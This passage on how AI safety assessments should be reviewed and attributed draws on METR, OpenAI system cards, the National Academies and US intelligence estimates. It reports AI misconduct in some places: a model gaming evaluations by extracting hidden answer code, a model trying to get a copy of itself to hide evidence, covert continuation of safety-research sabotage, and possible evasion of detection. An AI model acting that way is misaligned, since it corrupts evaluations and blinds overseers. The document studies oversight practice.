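These figures are too optimistic if reviewers share assumptions. The Reactor Safety Study addressed a similar problem in machines. Two safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million if the causes are unrelated, but once in 1,000 if a single shared part causes every failure. Similarly, three reviewers who think in exactly the same way will miss the error 70 per cent of the time instead of 34 per cent.

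Reviewers with the same training may miss the same kinds of error. Suppose half the errors in a draft are statistical and half biological, and each statistician has a 60 per cent chance of finding any given statistical error but no chance of finding a biological one. On average, three statisticians will miss 53 per cent of the errors, and ten will still miss 50 per cent. Two statisticians and a biologist who is equally good at finding biological errors will miss only 28 per cent. If each reviewer has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the draft, the chance of a leak is also lower with these three reviewers (1.5 per cent) than with ten statisticians (4.9 per cent).

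An assessor should therefore look for someone likely to disagree with the existing reviewers before adding another of their colleagues. For a survey of employees, this might be a psychologist who designs questionnaires, and for a chapter on glaciers, it might be a glaciologist. AI models can also help, as they did with FrontierMath, but ten copies of one model will probably make many of the same mistakes, especially if that model helped write the draft.

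Finding an error also does not improve a report if the authors don't correct it, as the IPCC's reviewers learned. Ten independent reviewers have a 97 per cent chance of finding the error between them, but if the authors act on only half of what reviewers find, about 51 per cent of errors will still be published. An assessor in that position would gain more by requiring the authors to answer every serious comment in writing than by adding an eleventh reviewer, and would not have to show the draft to anyone else.

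## Who answers for each statement

When an error survives review, readers need to know who should correct it and whose other statements they should now doubt. Review can make this harder, because people not named on the cover helped shape the text. A developer may summarise an outsider's finding in its own words, or an assessor may adopt a sentence the developer suggested. Authors who disagree may settle on a phrase vague enough for both sides to accept. Readers may also take a reviewer's name as a sign of approval.

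### Work that METR did not want called an audit

Some people mistakenly thought that METR had audited GPT-4 and Claude in its early work on the two models. METR wrote in a post on the Alignment Forum that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either one, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the companies to use its findings when deciding whether to release a model. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI let METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, test several early versions of GPT-4, but the team could not train the model further and never received the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better.

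OpenAI had disclosed these limits on access in the GPT-4 system card, but people still drew the wrong conclusion. The word "audit" suggests that an independent examiner would have told the public about a serious problem. METR's agreements did not allow it to do that, so its silence was not evidence that the models were safe.

### OpenAI's summary of METR's report on GPT-5.6

OpenAI regularly summarizes outside evaluations in its system cards. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, with a one-paragraph summary of METR's work. OpenAI labelled the paragraph as its own summary and linked to the full report, so readers can compare the two.

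METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

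OpenAI's summary correctly states that the model cheated unusually often and that METR did not trust the result. It leaves out all three figures. Leaving them out is defensible, since some readers would remember 270 hours and forget the warning. But readers of the summary can't learn from it that one decision about how to score cheating changed the result more than twentyfold.

OpenAI also added its own explanation, suggesting that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. The sentence begins with "We believe", but it appears in the middle of a paragraph about METR's findings, so a hurried reader could attribute it to METR. METR had mentioned other possible influences, including the model's own tendencies, the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. OpenAI's explanation is more flattering, because customers want a model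 that follows instructions and doesn't give up.

The summary omits METR's main warning about future models. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that if later models showed less misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection, and that an evaluator could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

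OpenAI's system card left out METR's praise as well as its warning. METR found it reassuring that the company had detected and reported these incidents. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* criticised METR for devoting much of a short report to this reassurance.

METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement was too uncertain to support this, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In its summary, OpenAI acknowledges that METR considered information from the company. But a journalist who shortened either organization's account to "METR found that the model cannot automate AI research" would leave out that the conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's evidence.

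The summary also doesn't mention that OpenAI had to approve METR's report, which METR disclosed at the top of the report. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Many people probably know METR's work only through system cards, and OpenAI could have passed on this warning in one sentence.

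METR's assurance about tone applies only to this report. Two months later, METR changed the tone of the Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, so an assessor needs to make such a statement for each report.

### Where the authorship is less clear

A developer's summary of an outside evaluation can be clearer than the original. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato agreed with a reader that METR should have specified which version it tested, and said OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point. He also listed METR's redactions, which included details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none affected METR's conclusions.

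According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers had METR's conclusion but not all the company statements that supported it. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers knew where they were relying on evidence they couldn't check.

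The GPT-5.6 system card also describes evaluations by SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI and Apollo Research, without saying who wrote the descriptions. The passage on UK AISI includes some unflattering results. In one test, UK AISI placed the model in situations where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of cases, and in 76 per cent of those it did not tell the user what it was doing. The passage ends with the judgment that these were "minor indications" of covert sabotage. Readers can't tell whether UK AISI or OpenAI chose the word "minor".

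The passage on Irregular contains a small numerical discrepancy. The card gives the model's success rate as 12 per cent on medium-difficulty hacking challenges and 5 per cent on hard ones. The counts under the chart are 10 out of 77 and 4 out of 67, which round to 13 and 6 per cent, so someone apparently rounded down. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but a reader who noticed it would again not know which organisation to ask.

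*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard display for test results, including whether the developer or an independent party reported each one. Every policy specialist interviewed for the project had raised this question. The display would also flag results that differ between reporting parties by more than a fixed threshold, although it does not account for differences due to chance. These labels would help, but a single label for METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 would hide its mixed origins. Labeling each piece of evidence would be more informative.

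### Companies without names

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR let the four participating companies keep some facts anonymous and avoided obvious comparisons between them. Anonymity probably made it easier for them to take part. Competitors could use a named company's admission of weak monitoring in their advertising, but an anonymous admission spreads the embarrassment across all four companies. METR said the participants had given it more direct access to non-public information than companies had in earlier evaluations. But they could also delete information and withdraw without announcement, so it is unclear how much of this access was due to anonymity.

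If readers learn from a report that one of four companies has weak monitoring, but not which one, customers can't avoid that company and journalists can't ask it for an explanation. The other three fall under suspicion too, because a reader who knows nothing else has to give each company a one in four chance of being the one with weak monitoring.

When companies aren't named, readers also can't tell which facts are about the same company. METR organised its evidence by whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. These are most dangerous when they occur together. For example, a report might say that agents at one company can disable its monitoring software, and that one company doesn't check its agents' activity at weekends. The danger is much greater if one company has both weaknesses than if two companies have one each.

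An assessor could call the participants Company A to Company D throughout, so that readers could connect the facts about each, but every added fact would make a company easier for people in the industry to recognise. The assessor could instead state whether any single company combined several serious weaknesses. The assessor could also agree with the companies to give their names to a regulator in confidence, or to publish the names after a year. By then the companies should have fixed the weaknesses, and readers could check whether they had.

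### Reviewers named after publication

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government and others, hide reviewers' names only until a report is published. A committee of experts writes each report. When all its members are satisfied with the draft, outside reviewers receive it along with a statement of the committee's task. The National Academies remove the reviewers' names before passing their comments to the committee, so that reviewers feel free to criticise the draft.

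The authors must consider every comment and submit a revised draft. An older description, reproduced by the EPA (2016), adds that the committee must answer the comments in detail but doesn't have to agree with them. One or two outside experts act as arbiters and decide whether the committee has dealt with the review properly. The study's sponsor cannot suggest changes. Nobody may release the report until the review is complete and all the authors have approved the revised text. After that, the authors can make only minor editorial corrections.

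The National Academies publish the reviewers' names and employers with each report. In one report, they thanked four reviewers and stated that the reviewers were "not asked to endorse the conclusions or recommendations" and had not seen the final draft. The committee and the institution took full responsibility for the text. Reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, so a reviewer may approve of the reasoning without sharing the conclusion.

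The Academies take similar care with reports of workshops, which don't represent an agreed position. Reviewers check that the text attributes each view to a participant, and they point out statements that readers could mistake for a consensus. Developers could apply the same check to their summaries of outside evaluations, ideally by asking the evaluator to do it.

This procedure makes clear who answers for a report but hides what the reviewers thought of it. According to the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, drafts and review documents stay confidential even after publication, and reviewers should not reveal their comments or any changes to the draft. If one of the four reviewers thought a conclusion was wrong and the committee kept it, readers would see her name but not her objection. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are more useful in this respect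 because they are published.

An AI assessor could keep reviewers' names off their comments during review, later publish the comments with the authors' replies, and list the reviewers separately. This would protect reviewers less in a small field, where authors may recognise a colleague's argument. With three reviewers, even a random guess at who wrote a comment has a one in three chance of being right. Comments from the assessed company should always carry its name, as agencies' comments on public audits do, because readers need to know that the company has a stake in the outcome.

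### Dissent in American intelligence estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative judgment on a subject. Up to 17 agencies and departments take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes how participants comment on a draft, discuss it at a meeting and send it for approval to a board of senior officials chaired by the Director of National Intelligence.

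Agencies that disagree can have their views recorded in the text or in footnotes, much as states could under the Oxford proposal for the UN panel. Best (2010) explains in *Intelligence Estimates* that the law requires the estimate to include alternative views when the council that prepares it considers this appropriate. The conclusions are officially the director's position, even if he personally disagrees with them. Robert Gates, then deputy head of the CIA, wrote in 1987 that his late superior William Casey had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with, then given policymakers his own opinion separately.

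US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, after less than three weeks of work. Most of them judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for the nuclear programme insufficient. The Air Force's intelligence director also disagreed with the judgment that Iraq's drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons.

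That estimate was secret, but one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). A Senate committee later compared the two texts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the public version left out the Air Force's dissent on drones, although the Air Force was mainly responsible for analysing that technology. It also left out an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

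Many sentences in the secret estimate began with "we assess" or "we judge". The editors removed these words from the public version, so judgments became statements of fact. Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that the reason was purely stylistic. They had expected the document to represent the whole government, so "we" no longer seemed appropriate. Their explanation is believable, and it shows how an ordinary edit can remove the only sign of who made a judgment.

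Someone also added the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence about how Iraq could deliver biological weapons. The committee asked the head of the CIA and the official who oversaw the estimate who was responsible. A committee aide said neither knew. A dated record of each change and its author would have shown who added the words.

Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the evidence did not support the estimate's main judgments, so better editing would not have fixed the estimate. The committee also found that even the secret version failed to explain the uncertainties adequately. The dissenting agencies had recorded their objections, but the majority did not change its conclusions. Recorded dissent gives readers a reason to doubt a conclusion, but it helps only if they see it and take it seriously.

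### What changed after 2002

In 2004, Congress ordered regular evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The National Intelligence University notes that a 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence in a judgment and explain the basis for it. The agencies also began to emphasise and explain their disagreements. A commission on the failure had warned that vague wording could hide cases where the dissenting agency knew more about the subject than the majority.

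The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the current rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must distinguish between the information they received, their assumptions and their judgments. They must also keep likelihood separate from confidence. For example, someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, while someone who has heard a rumour that the coin is weighted might put the chance at 90 per cent with very little confidence. To prevent confusion, analysts may not express a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

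Each likelihood term has a numerical range. For instance, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. With this scale, Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would have had several answer options below 50 per cent instead of one.

ODNI's *ICD 206* requires analysts to give a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a particular source, and also lets them describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. In an AI assessment, an endnote might read "developer's written answer, not verified". Such notes would let readers quickly see how much of a chapter relies on the developer's unverified statements.

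US intelligence agencies took 17 months to produce their 2007 estimate on Iran. Its published summary began by saying, "with high confidence", that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* describes the furious controversy that followed, because the sentence seemed to undermine the case for both sanctions and military action. The estimate's judgment that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons received less attention. Senior intelligence officials then resisted publishing such summaries. The agencies had worded the summary carefully to make clear what they believed and how sure they were, but they couldn't control which sentence people would quote.

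### One finding with its sources

The imagined developer from earlier sections claims that its monitoring would stop criminals from using its model to break into networks. The developer made 200 attempts to misuse the model, and the monitoring stopped 184 (92 per cent). The assessor made 20 attempts of its own, and the monitoring stopped 13 (65 per cent). It would be accurate to write that "in 220 tests, the monitoring stopped 90 per cent of attempts", but readers couldn't tell from this who ran the tests or how much the two sets of results differed. The combined figure is close to the developer's only because the developer made ten times as many attempts.

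The assessor could publish this record instead:

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Assessor's claim | The monitoring is likely (55 to 80 per cent) to stop more than half of such attempts by criminals with modest skills. |
| Assessor's confidence | Low, because the assessor made only 20 attempts. |
| Evidence from the assessor | The monitoring stopped 13 of 20 attempts in May. |
| Evidence from the developer | The monitoring stopped 184 of 200 attempts. The assessor read a summary of these tests but not the records. |
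| Developer's objection | Five of the seven attempts that the assessor got past the monitoring used a trick that the developer has since blocked. |
| Assessor's reply | The assessor has not tested the new version, so the claim applies to the system as it was in May. |
| Reviewer's dissent | One of three outside reviewers, who designs monitoring systems, would make no claim about criminals. Researchers wrote all 220 attempts, and criminals may try other methods. |
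| Change after the developer's comments | The draft said the monitoring "often fails". The assessor replaced this with the figures at the developer's request. |

A reader can now reach her own conclusion. If she believes the developer's repair works, she can raise the assessor's result from 13 to 18 out of 20. If the reviewer persuades her, she can disregard both sets of tests as evidence about criminals. If someone later finds a mistake in the 200 attempts, she will know that the developer has to correct it and that the assessor's 13 out of 20 is unaffected.

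The dissent should describe the reviewer's relevant expertise, because otherwise readers may give a poorly informed objection as much weight as a well-informed one. The reviewer should be able to choose whether to give her name, since she may prefer to remain anonymous if she hopes to work with the developer again. Even without her name, a description such as "designs monitoring systems" may be enough for colleagues to identify her.

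Few people would read a long report that treated every sentence this way, so an assessor should keep such records only for the few conclusions that someone might base a decision on. The summary needs a shorter version, such as "The assessor thinks the monitoring probably stops most attempts, relying partly on the developer's own tests; one of three reviewers disagrees." If the developer quotes the finding in its system card, it should quote that whole sentence.
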